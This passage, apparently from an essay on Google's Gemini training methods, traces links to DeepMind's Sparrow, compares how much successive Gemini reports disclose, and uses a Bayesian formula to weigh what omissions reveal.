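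Kavukcuoglu's involvement in Sparrow is weaker evidence than his prominence suggests, because he and Demis Hassabis were research advisers and the paper doesn't credit either with building any part of it.

Different people led the Gemini app and the model's human-data work. Heng-Tze Cheng, who co-wrote the LaMDA paper, was one of the app's research leaders. Jack Krawczyk, the Bard manager who had told colleagues that "Bard is not search", led the product. The app's team decided how answers and their sources would look, so this continuity may help explain why the app treated evidence much as Bard had.

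Other Sparrow authors helped shape Google DeepMind's later studies of human judgement, including STAR, so the ideas survived at the company, at least in research. The contributor list covers only Gemini 1.0, so it doesn't show who was still there when Google trained later versions.

### What silence can show

Google may also use some of these methods without saying so. Its documents have become much less detailed about training:

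| Document | What it contains about training on human judgement |
|---|---|
| Sparrow paper, 2022 | All 23 rules, verdicts per rule, prompts, rating screens, reward formulas and raters' demographics |
| Gemini 1.0 report, 2023 | The stages of post-training and about 20 harm types, without the number of ratings or the raters' instructions |
| Gemini 2.5 report, 2025 | The Data Reward Model and the Critic, without the rubrics or how the scores combine |
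| Gemini 3 Pro card, 2025 | One sentence on the kinds of post-training data |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash card, 2026 | A reference to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash |

Google has not given a full list of its methods, even when asked directly. Stanford CRFM did not give Google the point for disclosing how it acquires data, partly because Google's answer used the words "for example", so readers couldn't tell whether it was complete.

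Google still publishes a great deal about safety, but it now writes much more about how it tests for dangerous abilities than about how it teaches a model to behave. The chapter on the most serious risks in its Gemini 4 Argon report runs from page 13 to beyond page 90.

How much an omission tells us depends on how detailed the document is. Suppose *p* is the chance, before reading a report, that Google uses a method, and *m* is the chance that the report would leave the method out even if Google did use it. If the report doesn't mention it, the chance that Google uses it is

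$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{not mentioned}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)}$$

Suppose *p*, the prior chance that Google trains on human verdicts about individual rules, is one half. In a report as thorough as the Sparrow paper, *m*, the chance of leaving out a practice that was used, might be 0.2, and an omission would lower the chance that Google uses it to about 17 percent. In a model card with one sentence on the subject, *m* might be 0.95, and the chance would still be 49 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why we can't tell from the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 documents whether Google trains this way.

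The Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 reports are better evidence because they describe what Google used instead. It used a single overall reward model for Gemini 1.0 and the Critic for Gemini 2.5. Neither report rules out an additional classifier like Sparrow's, but both make one less likely, since it would have done much the same job.

Google may have done safety work that it hasn't yet documented publicly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to publish information about its models' abilities, limits and risks. When Fortune asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card in April 2025, a spokesperson replied that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Google may also have tested Gemini 4 Carbon without yet publishing its card. Google DeepMind's list had no card for that model when the newest entry was dated 5 November 2026, eight days after the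 announcement, though Google may not yet have opened the model to everyone.

Secrecy can't explain why features that users would see are missing. If Gemini showed a verified quote beside its claims, anyone with the app would know. Even a hidden filter on quotations would have stopped Gemini from misquoting its sources, which Gemini often did in the broadcasters' 2025 test. The free app probably had no strict reward threshold at that time either, since the assistants in that test almost never declined a question.
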